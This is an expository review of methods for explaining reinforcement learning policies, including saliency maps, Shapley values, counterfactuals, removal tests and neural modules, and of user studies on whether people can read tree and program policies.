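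Weng judges a program by how easy it is to maintain, not by its number of lines. A 500-line program with separate parts and good tests may be easier to maintain than an 80-line program in which every line affects every other. This is a sensible standard for a coding agent, which can run the tests after each edit. A person who has to approve the controller needs more than that, because tests cover only the situations someone thought to include.

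## Tests of post-hoc explanations and why continuous control resists them

An engineer who already has a good neural policy may prefer to keep it and explain its actions afterwards. This doesn't lower the return, because the network still chooses the actions. But a wrong explanation doesn't lower the return either, so it can go unnoticed unless someone tests it separately.

### Explaining one torque of a running robot

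Suppose a neural policy controlling HalfCheetah applies a torque of 0.8 to the back thigh at one moment in the stride, and an engineer asks why. On CartPole the question would be clear, since the only alternative to pushing right is pushing left. But a torque of 0.8 has infinitely many alternatives. With 0.79 the robot would move almost identically, while −0.8 would drive the leg the other way, so the relevant reasons depend on which alternative the engineer has in mind.

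The effect of a torque at the thigh also depends on the other joints. The same torque might drive the body forwards if the shin and foot are pressing against the ground, or only swing the leg if the foot is in the air. Explaining one torque alone leaves out the other five that help determine its effect.

Much of that effect comes later. The push may change how the foot lands ten time steps afterwards (half a second of simulated time), but by then the policy has chosen another 60 torques that also influence the landing.

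The engineer could test whether the body's tilt mattered by changing it and checking whether the torque changes. But if the height and joint angles stay fixed, tilting the body forwards can push the front foot into the ground. Training never included such a state, so the network's output there is poor evidence of how it normally works.

Even a correct explanation may mean little to the person who asked for it. Anyone who has seen Pong understands "the ball is above the paddle", but few people can picture a front shin turning at −4 radians per second.

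### Saliency maps and altered games

A program typically makes a saliency map by blurring or covering a small part of the image and measuring how much the network's scores for the actions change. Other versions use the gradient of those scores or cover whole objects. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers had used such maps to explain game-playing agents and found 46 claims in 11 papers. In 40 cases, researchers used the map to explain what the agent had learned, but they backed only three of the 46 claims with further experiments. Some claims were impossible to refute, such as one that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

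Atrey and her co-authors then tested three claims of this kind, using a version of the Atari games that lets researchers change the game's state directly. In Breakout, agents are known for opening a tunnel through the bricks and sending the ball behind them. A saliency map highlighted the tunnel, suggesting that the agent had learned to aim at it. The researchers then moved the whole wall, including the tunnel, sideways. The highlight on the tunnel weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The agent may still aim at tunnels in some places, but the map does not support the claim that it does so in general.

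In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency map highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the agent's figure. The researchers altered the score in four ways. They reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, typically because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed much the same. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27. So the map had highlighted a feature that affected the agent's reward, but the strength of the highlight barely predicted how much changing that feature would reduce the reward.

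Across 1,000 frames, the saliency of enemies was at best very weakly related to their distance from the agent, although closer enemies had also seemed to be highlighted more. Moving enemies closer or further away had practically no effect on their saliency.

Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. Their evidence comes from one type of network on two games. The Pong agents described earlier are another example, because their saliency maps gave no sign that the agents depended on the opponent.

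The gradient version also works without images and requires no alternative action. For HalfCheetah, it gives how much each of the six torques responds to a tiny change in each of the 17 state values, or 102 numbers per step. For a linear policy, these numbers are the weights (apart from any rescaling of the inputs), but for a network they change from step to step. In both cases, each number describes the effect of changing one variable alone, which a real robot can rarely do.

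It would be harder to check the result on HalfCheetah with the method Atrey and her co-authors used. They changed scenes without altering their meaning, for example by shifting a wall of bricks. The obvious equivalent is to move the robot along its track, but its position on the track is not among the 17 inputs. Almost any other change alters the robot's stride, so it is unclear what a faithful explanation should look like afterwards.

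### Dividing the credit for a torque

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a result fairly among the participants who produced it. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has two. A party's Shapley value is how much it changes the outcome when it joins a coalition, averaged over all the orders in which the parties could join. Any two parties together have a majority, so each party's value is one third.

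In an explanation of an action, the state variables take the place of the parties. With discrete actions, the Shapley values divide up the probability of the chosen action. This fails for real-valued torques because any exact torque normally has probability zero, so Beechey and his co-authors instead divide up the mean torque that the policy would apply in that state. The Shapley values add up to the difference between this torque and the policy's average over all the states it visits. If that average is 0.1, the values explain why the thigh received 0.8 instead of 0.1. The average supplies the missing alternative, though an engineer might want to know why the torque was not zero, which is a slightly different question.

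The calculation also requires the torque the policy would choose given only some of the variables. But a trained policy is undefined for partial inputs, as *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) notes. One solution is to average the torque over visited states that match the known values. Another is to keep the known values and fill in the rest from randomly chosen states, as if the variables were independent.

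The choice can change the explanation. Suppose a policy sets the thigh torque equal to the body's tilt and ignores the body's height, but tilt and height always rise and fall together in the robot's stride. The average torque is 0, and the current tilt is 0.5.

| | Average over matching states | Fill in from random states |
|---|---|---|
| Torque with both variables known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Torque with only tilt known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
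| Torque with only height known | 0.5 | 0 |
| Torque with neither known | 0 | 0 |
| Credit for tilt | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Credit for height | 0.25 | 0 |

Filling in from matching states gives half the credit to a variable that the policy never uses. An engineer who read this explanation might replace the height sensor to fix a faulty torque, which would not help. Filling in from random states gives the right answer here, but only by combining tilts and heights that never occur together. That is harmless with such a simple rule, but a neural network could output almost anything in impossible states. Beechey and colleagues prefer matching states for this reason, but insist that users need to know which assumption the numbers depend on.

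When there are several torques, each needs its own set of Shapley values. Explaining one HalfCheetah action therefore takes 102 numbers, as many as there are weights in an entire linear policy for the task, and the next action needs a new set. Summaries can help. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) explains a controller for industrial compressed air with averages over many inputs, plots of each variable's credit against its value, and breakdowns of single decisions. Plant engineers can use the plots to check whether the response to pressure makes physical sense, partly because they already know what pressure means.

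Exact Shapley values also take too much computation. HalfCheetah's 17 variables form 131,072 subsets, and Humanoid's 348 form about 10¹⁰⁵. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains neural networks to predict the values instead. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight variables and 53 states, which is small enough to compute the exact values. Training also converged reliably on a version with 36 variables and at least 280 billion states, but the accuracy of those explanations is unknown because nobody can compute the exact values.

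All of these experiments used discrete actions. Beechey and Şimşek expect their method to adapt easily to continuous actions but see continuous states as a serious difficulty. The method requires information about which values occur together, and recorded experience covers a high-dimensional space only sparsely. For a similar reason, the longer theoretical paper gives no worked example for continuous control.

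### Credit for return

Shapley values for a torque explain only the current action. To include that action's consequences, Beechey et al. also define Shapley values for return. A variable receives credit if hiding it from the policy in the current state, while leaving all variables visible in every other state, would lower the return.

They illustrate the difference with a car that follows road signs. At the first junction the sign points right, but the road to the left is equally short, so the sign determines the car's action but gets no credit for its return. At the second junction a wrong turn takes the car off the map. If the car had to guess there, its expected return would fall from 9 to 4, so the sign's direction gets a credit of 5 if the car relies on it alone.

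On HalfCheetah, this could in principle separate important torques from unimportant ones. But a running robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so hiding a variable in one state affects a single action that lasts 0.05 seconds. The policy receives every variable again at the next step and can correct the error. The credit could therefore be tiny even for a variable the robot cannot run without. Hiding the variable for a whole stride would be more informative but would require a different definition.

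Another option is to apply Shapley values to a value function, the network's estimate of future return. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) shows that this does not explain performance, because hiding a variable changes the estimate, but the estimate is still for an agent that observes every variable. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) computes Shapley values from such an estimate and uses them to guide training on three continuous control tasks. These values may well help the agent learn, but they describe what drives the estimate, not why the policy chose a particular torque.

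### Small changes that would have worked better

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the result to change. Such explanations are under-represented in reinforcement learning, according to Saulières, and most of the existing methods assume discrete actions. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, developed one for real-valued actions. Given a recorded sequence of actions, they look for a similar sequence that earns more reward. They measure the difference between the two as

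```
distance = Σ |aₜ − a′ₜ| / (|aₜ| + δ)        summed over all steps t
```

where aₜ is the original action, a′ₜ is the new one and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They then train a new policy to maximise the return minus a multiple of this distance. One application is insulin dosing for a simulated diabetes patient. In an example covering one hour, the recorded doses earned a reward of 12.8, and a sequence with slightly different doses earned 13.7. The user can also fix the action in some states, for instance to follow a doctor's instructions when blood sugar is low.

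On LunarLander with real-valued thrust, the method found a better sequence for 81% of the test recordings. Rerunning the original policy did so for 61%, so many of the recordings were easy to improve on. When the researchers trained and tested with several strengths of gravity, the figures were 82% and 50%. Forcing both engine commands to zero whenever the craft's sideways speed was low reduced the success rate to 31% with one gravity setting and 42% with several. Each test set contained only 12 recordings of 20 steps.

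This approach avoids several of the difficulties with HalfCheetah. The higher return defines which alternative to compare with, the simulator computes the later effects, and every state in the new sequence is physically possible. But the distance measure suits insulin better than torques. With δ = 0.01, changing a torque from 0.8 to 0.9 would add 0.12 to the distance, while changing it from 0 to 0.1 would add 10. Torques repeatedly pass through zero in a running stride, so the search would avoid changing them at those moments for no physical reason.

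Neither task has more than two action values per step. HalfCheetah has six torques per step, so twenty steps contain 120, and the method does not limit how many of them may change. A reader could see 120 small changes without learning which ones produced the improvement. The explanation also shows only what would have worked better, not what led the original policy to produce its actions.

### Simple models that hold near one state

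A local surrogate is a simple model that imitates the network only near one state. For HalfCheetah, an engineer could sample states near the current one, record the network's torques and fit six linear formulas, with 102 coefficients in total plus a constant for each torque. The formulas would describe how the torques vary without reference to an alternative action. But sampling each variable separately would again produce impossible states, and using only recorded states would leave too few nearby examples.

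Rudin's objection also applies to local surrogates, because they only approximate the network. *xSRL* (2024) measures such errors. It explains agents by summarising the whole policy and estimating the risk and expected task reward of their actions. For agents with added safety mechanisms, the normalised error in the risk estimates was at least 33%. An operator who uses these estimates to decide when to intervene would need to allow for a wide margin.

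Distillation extends the surrogate from one neighbourhood to the whole policy. If the inputs are images, *ReShap* first uses a neural network to compress each one into a short list of features. A person can follow a rule over these features but may not know what they represent.

### Removing inputs and running the robot again

Researchers commonly test whether an explanation is faithful by removing the inputs it marks as critical and measuring how far the agent's performance falls, as *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. Removing the unmarked inputs should make little difference.

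"Removing" an input means replacing it with something else. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, warns that the results are sensitive to the replacement and to the size of the removed parts. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent. One measure checks whether the credits add up to the model's output. Shapley values pass this check by construction, so passing is no evidence that they are faithful.

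Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, applied a removal test to a policy with continuous actions and let the effects play out. The policy is a large neural network that controls a simulated robot arm using two cameras, the arm's own position and a written instruction. For each of 30 tasks, they took one successful run and divided it into three to six phases at points where the movement changed. They treated each type of input in each phase as a block:

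```
1. choose some blocks to remove, such as the wrist camera in phase 2
2. start the task again from the same position
3. during those phases, replace the chosen inputs with an average image,
   an average arm position or an empty instruction
4. let the robot carry on from wherever this leads, and record whether
   it completes the task
```

They repeated this for many combinations and calculated each block's Shapley value for success. A task with five phases has 20 blocks, and their sampling method needs 2,688 simulated runs, whereas testing every combination would take about a million.

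The table compares this ranking of the blocks with simpler rankings. The middle column summarises how much the robot's success fell when Kim and Park removed the one to five highest-ranked blocks. The last column summarises how much success the robot regained when it received only those blocks. Higher values are better in both columns.

| Ranking method | Loss after removing top blocks | Success regained with only top blocks |
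|---|---|---|
| Shapley values for task success | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Removing one block at a time | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Ranking inputs by the immediate change in the action, which is what a saliency map measures, worked far better than a random ranking but missed some inputs that mattered for the outcome. This is direct evidence that delayed effects can make explanations of single actions misleading. However, the comparison favours the Shapley ranking, because Kim and Park used task success, with the same replacement inputs, both to calculate that ranking and to judge it. The Shapley ranking's advantage over removing one block at a time was clear only in the last column.

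The runs also showed how an early disturbance spreads. Some pairs of inputs could partly replace each other. When the earlier input in a pair was missing, the average distance between the robot's hand and its original path grew from 2.4 to 10.5 centimetres. The later input often still allowed the robot to complete the task, usually without returning to that path. Losing an input can therefore look serious in an explanation of how the robot moves but harmless if the explanation covers only whether the robot completes the task.

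Kim and Park explain the success of the whole task, so they do not have to explain each motor command separately. Their blocks also have names that a layperson understands. However, the explanations are coarse: they can show that the wrist camera mattered in the second phase, but not what in its image did. The average images are also unnatural, although grey, blurred and noisy replacements gave broadly similar rankings, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.82.

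None of these tests compares an explanation with the network's true mechanism, because nobody knows it. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) used the Atari console as a test object because its mechanism is completely known. They rewrote it so that gradient methods work on it, and their versions matched a reference emulator exactly on all 64 games they checked. Researchers can now use an explanation method to identify which part of the console's memory produced a given pixel, then check the answer. So far, Maier and colleagues have shown only that this is feasible, with a small study of how the joystick affects the screen. A method that passed would still need testing on trained networks, which are organised very differently from a console.

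### Looking for modules inside the network

The methods so far examine only the policy's inputs and outputs. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) look inside the policy for groups of units that do separate jobs. Ordinary training tends to mix these jobs together, so the researchers modify it by giving each unit a position on a plane and penalising connections, longer ones more heavily. The algorithm also periodically swaps units within a layer if this shortens important connections. After training, a second algorithm searches for groups of units that are strongly connected to each other and active together.

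The researchers tested this on small grid tasks in which an agent has to reach a goal or the correct key. As the penalty increased, the policy networks split into one module for each axis of movement. One module used horizontal coordinates to choose between left and right, and the other used vertical coordinates to choose between up and down. In the key task, the modules continued to share the input that identifies the correct key because both needed it. The researchers then changed weights inside a module and observed how the agent's behaviour changed, which tests the module's role more directly than a picture of its connections does.

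This method is only partly post-hoc, and returns fell moderately as the penalty increased. In the tasks with moving obstacles, the networks also relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles, so more readable networks may avoid obstacles less reliably.

Soligo and colleagues tested only discrete movements in a grid, where the axes are separate by design. HalfCheetah's legs share a body, so a push from the back leg changes what the front leg must do. A penalty strong enough to separate the legs might remove connections that coordinate them, but this has not been tried. For robot arms, Kim and Park cite two studies from 2026 that use sparse autoencoders to break down a policy's internal activity into simpler features, then relate these features to actions or events. Kim and Park note that such features do not directly show when the robot needs each input or how that input's effects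 spread.

### Which difficulties remain with a readable policy?

A readable equation solves some of these problems. The engineer can calculate and compare the torques for any two states, so no explanation method has to choose the alternative. The engineer can also see which variables the policy uses without querying impossible states or dividing credit between correlated variables.

The remaining difficulties come from the robot and its task. *SMOSE* (2024) trains policies that switch between several small linear controllers, and it prints the controllers for a simulated four-legged robot. Two of the torques for the front right leg are, with small terms left out:

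```
torque 1  ≈  3.1·(torso orientation, z) − 1.6·(angle of the same joint)
torque 2  ≈  2.3·(torso orientation, z)
```

These formulas are short enough to calculate in one's head, yet the paper says only that the two torques together "seem to" make the leg take a step, which then reduces the z-orientation. The formulas cannot establish this because the gait also depends on the physics of the body, as it did for the linear Humanoid policies. The inputs are also hard to picture. The orientation values are parts of a quaternion, four numbers that together encode a rotation, so the z-value is not simply an angle.

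To test the claim, an engineer could set the coefficient 3.1 to zero, run the simulation and see whether the leg still steps. Soligo and her co-authors ran the same kind of experiment on their modules, but the equation makes it easier to choose what to change.

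## Studies with people: whether readers understand these policies

Researchers usually call a policy interpretable because of its form. Saulières lists 88 works up to 2024 on interpretable policies, of which 54 learn such a policy directly and 34 fit one to an opaque policy. Few studies have people read the resulting policies, and most of those are small. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues, about an earlier method for learning tree policies, that without human experiments it is unclear how far trees are easier to understand than black boxes.

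### Working out one action by hand

Silva and colleagues asked 15 people to trace CartPole policies in an online questionnaire. Each participant saw a hardened decision tree, a decision list (a tree in which one answer to every test leads straight to an action) and a simplified neural network. For each policy, they predicted the action in five states and then rated how understandable and useful it was. Participants finished significantly faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and they rated the tree and the list higher.

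Silva and colleagues did not report how many predictions were correct, so some of the fast answers may have been wrong. To spare participants frustration, they also replaced the network that had learned to balance the pole with a simplified version that had binary weights and no activation functions. Without activation functions, a network of any depth reduces to a linear map, so participants were comparing trees with layers of sums. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up.

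The hardened tree for CartPole had lost almost none of its return, unlike the one for LunarLander. The study included no soft trees.

Paleja and colleagues measured accuracy as well as time. Their 34 participants worked with policies for driving on either Interstate 94 or the multi-lane ring. Each participant used a tree, a paragraph stating a tree's rules, and a neural network, calculating an acceleration and a lane change for three inputs with each. They got more answers right with the tree than with the network. They were also faster with the tree and the paragraph than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable. The results were similar for the two roads.

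Participants did not improve with practice. They were fastest and most accurate on the first of the three inputs, perhaps because they got tired or because the first input involved fewer cars. Seeing a picture of the traffic did not help either, and accuracy was slightly lower with it. Paleja and colleagues split the participants by road and by whether they saw the picture, which leaves eight or nine people per group if the groups were equal. A modest benefit could easily go undetected in groups that small. The picture may also have been of little use because a person can do this arithmetic without thinking about traffic.

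Much of the tree's advantage may come from its shorter calculation. The state on Interstate 94 has 19 values, and an ordinary network uses all of them. In a tree with four leaves and two variables per formula, one decision takes two tests and two formulas, so the reader needs at most six of those values.

### What people prefer and what helps them

*Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger study, with 231 people. Participants received the policy of a simulated self-driving car as a decision tree, a program or text. They predicted the car's behaviour better with the tree but preferred the text, and their experience with computing also affected the results. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023) discusses the study further and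 argues that designers have to consider individual users if they want people to adopt explanations. One participant said the tree had drawn attention to the other car that mattered most for the decision, which suggests some understanding of the car's behaviour as well as the ability to calculate an output.

Studies that collect only ratings are hard to interpret because preference and performance can diverge. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate Pong policies. The policies came from NUDGE, SCoBots, INSIGHT and the researchers' own method, INTERPRETER, which turns a distilled tree into Python if-statements. Participants rated how well they could tell which inputs mattered, how the policy used them, and whether the agent acted for the right reasons. INTERPRETER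 scored highest on all three questions, and NUDGE came second. The study did not ask participants to predict actions or find faults. Kohler and colleagues call it limited and want to repeat it with people from outside machine learning.

Their editing experiments are better evidence that an expert can use such a program. In Seaquest, the original agent rescued at least one diver in 18.6% of cases. The researchers added one if-statement that sends the submarine up, depending on a diver's position, and the figure rose to 98.5%. In Pong, the program used the opponent's height in one of its six tests. Replacing it with the ball's height left the normal score about the same and prevented it from dropping when the opponent stood still after returning the ball. However, the researchers who made these edits had also developed the method, and already knew about the flaw in Pong from the work on SCoBots.

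Another INTERPRETER program is hard to read even though it copies a simple rule perfectly. A human expert's rule for fertilising maize applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The program applies the same amounts, but one of its tests checks whether nitrogen minus days since planting is below −17.5, and another subtracts biomass from nitrogen. A specialist in agriculture confirmed that the program relies on sensible quantities, although subtracting days from nitrogen has no physical meaning.

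### Correct answers without understanding

The *ReShap* study gave 50 people a decision tree for the Atari game MsPacman and asked them to infer the agent's action in selected states. Participants also watched pairs of game clips, one from the neural policy and one from the readable policy, and rated how much they trusted each agent. An earlier version of this work, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, concludes that the approach substantially improves people's understanding. It traces one decision as follows, with rounded numbers:

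```
feature 12 = 8,494    at most 14,173?    yes
feature 4  =   531    at most  2,305?    yes
feature 2  = 5,753    at most  6,695?    yes   →   action 7
```

Anyone who can compare two numbers will trace the tree correctly, but the features have no names, so the reader learns nothing about ghosts, pellets or walls. High accuracy would show that the tree is easy to trace, which is a much weaker result than showing that readers understand how the agent plays.

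Two other recent studies involved people and tree policies but did not test whether people could read the trees. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants read text explanations of two search-and-rescue agents, judged whether they were reasonable and helpful, and predicted each agent's next move. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), 20 volunteers played the cooperative cooking game Overcooked with artificial partners, including one controlled by a tree. These games measured how well the agent cooperates, which it could do even if nobody understood its tree.

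### Evidence borrowed from classification

Kohler and colleagues compared 40,000 distilled policies, using computing time and program size as proxies for readability. They defended these proxies partly on the grounds that the results agreed with earlier user studies. By their account, those studies showed that people find decision trees easier to understand than linear maps, oblique trees and neural networks, and that within each class, a model's size affects how easy it is to understand. The works they cite include Freitas and colleagues (2010) on predicting protein function, Martens and colleagues (2011) on classification models from a user's perspective, Freitas (2014) and Lavrač (1999).

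These works all concern classification or data mining, and some are not experiments. Freitas's 2014 article is a position paper, according to its title, and Lavrač's article reviews data-mining techniques for medicine. Agreement with them is therefore weak evidence that the proxies measure how well people understand a controller.

A classifier makes one decision per case, so a doctor who follows a decision tree to a patient's diagnosis has traced the whole decision. A HalfCheetah policy makes 1,000 decisions per episode. If each took a reader 30 seconds, tracing a single 50-second run would take more than eight hours. A reader who gets each action right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of tracing 20 steps without an error, if errors are independent. The reader would also need to know the next state after every action, which depends on physics that the policy doesn't contain.

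Kohler and colleagues recognise that an operator might have to read a policy many times in one episode. When they added up computing time over whole episodes, the trade-offs between return and readability stayed the same. But these totals can be misleading when episode length depends on the policy. An Acrobot episode ends as soon as the agent succeeds, so a better policy could appear more readable because it finishes sooner.

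A reader who traces every action correctly may still not foresee the behaviour. When the car in MountainCar is rolling left, away from the goal, SYMPOL's tree pushes it further left to build up speed, and a reader who checked only that action might think it was a mistake. Most people can imagine a car in a valley, but predicting how six torques will move a running robot is much harder.

### Language models as readers

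Studies with people are slow and expensive, so Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, proposed using language models as readers instead. Their score, called LINT, measures how well a program survives translation into plain language and back:

```
1. a language model explains the program in everyday words,
   without going through it line by line
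2. a second copy checks the explanation for programming terms
3. a third copy writes five new programs from the explanation alone
4. the score is the similarity in behaviour between the original
   and the closest of the five
```

The researchers tested the score with GPT-4 on programs deliberately made harder to read. For ten small programming problems, the model rebuilt every normal program but none of the confusing versions, which had won prizes in a contest for unreadable code. The researchers also added lines of code that have no effect to policies for MicroRTS, a real-time strategy game. The table shows how often the rebuilt policy chose the same action as the original.

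| Policies | No useless lines | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 written by a search algorithm | 94.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| 10 written by people | 98% | 92% | 85% |

Different policies can often match because many actions in MicroRTS simply send workers to collect resources. A different policy picked at random from the first group matched the original 73.3% of the time. With 23 useless lines added, the rebuilt policies were therefore no closer to the originals, on this measure, than a policy picked at random.

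The score clearly responds to clutter, but how well it matches human judgement is unknown. Bashir and colleagues assumed, plausibly, that useless lines make a program harder for people to understand, but they did not ask anyone to read the programs. They still regard user studies as the gold standard, and they cite software engineering research that found no effective measure of how understandable code is.

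The score might differ from people's judgement for several reasons. The researchers point out that a language model may have much more knowledge of strategy games than a beginner who wants to learn from the policy. Kohler and colleagues similarly suspect that explanations of INSIGHT's equations draw more on the language model's prior knowledge of the game than on the equations. A newer model might also rebuild programs that GPT-4 could not, which would raise their scores without making them easier for people to read.

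A rebuilt program can also behave correctly when the explanation omits part of the original logic. In one MicroRTS policy, a nested loop prioritizes training workers over everything else. The explanation omitted this priority, and the rebuilt program lacked the loop. It still behaved identically because, at the start of the game, the player cannot yet afford or carry out any of the competing actions.

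An explanation of a policy with many numbers could get a perfect score while teaching a person little. Explanations are allowed to include numbers, so a model could in principle list all 102 weights of a linear HalfCheetah policy in sentences, and another model could rebuild the policy exactly from that list. Bashir and colleagues foresaw this problem for neural networks and banned line-by-line explanations to prevent it. Their experiments do not show whether the ban would work for a long linear policy, since the MicroRTS programs choose among discrete commands.

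### Which policies have people read?

| Study | Readers | Task | Inputs to the policy | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | 15 | CartPole | 4 | one of two pushes |
| Tambwekar and colleagues | 231 | highway driving | 16 | one driving action |
| Paleja and colleagues | 34 | driving on two kinds of road | 19 or 66 | acceleration and lane change |
| Kohler and colleagues | 19 | Pong | object positions | one joystick action |
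| *ReShap* | 50 | MsPacman | 16 unnamed features | one of nine joystick actions |

Of the five studies, only the one by Paleja and colleagues used policies with more than one output, and those had two. It also used the largest states, although its trees let readers ignore most of the values. None of the studies used a MuJoCo robot.

Readable policies for such robots were available. Kohler and colleagues report that INTERPRETER's tree programs matched their neural teachers on HalfCheetah and Swimmer, though not on Walker2d or Hopper. But their user study could not use these robots, because it needed a task for which all four methods had a policy, and NUDGE and INSIGHT work only with discrete actions.

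Calling a HalfCheetah policy interpretable because it is a tree or a program therefore means extrapolating from much simpler policies. Some researchers who work on readable policies are cautious about this. Bashir and colleagues think oblique trees are probably interpretable when they are small and have few inputs, but not when they are deep and have many. Ringer and Tokic, whose HalfCheetah tree had up to 1,024 leaves, write that controlled user studies are still needed to find out whether pruning helps people. Paleja and colleagues write that real-valued outputs such as a steering angle may mean little to users without further processing.

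A more demanding study would ask questions that participants cannot answer by tracing one action. Participants could read the Pong tree that follows the opponent's paddle and predict what happens when the opponent becomes invisible. For HalfCheetah, they could read a policy and choose which of several video clips shows the gait it produces. In the Pong study, a second group should watch the agent play without seeing its tree, to test whether reading the tree adds anything to watching the agent.
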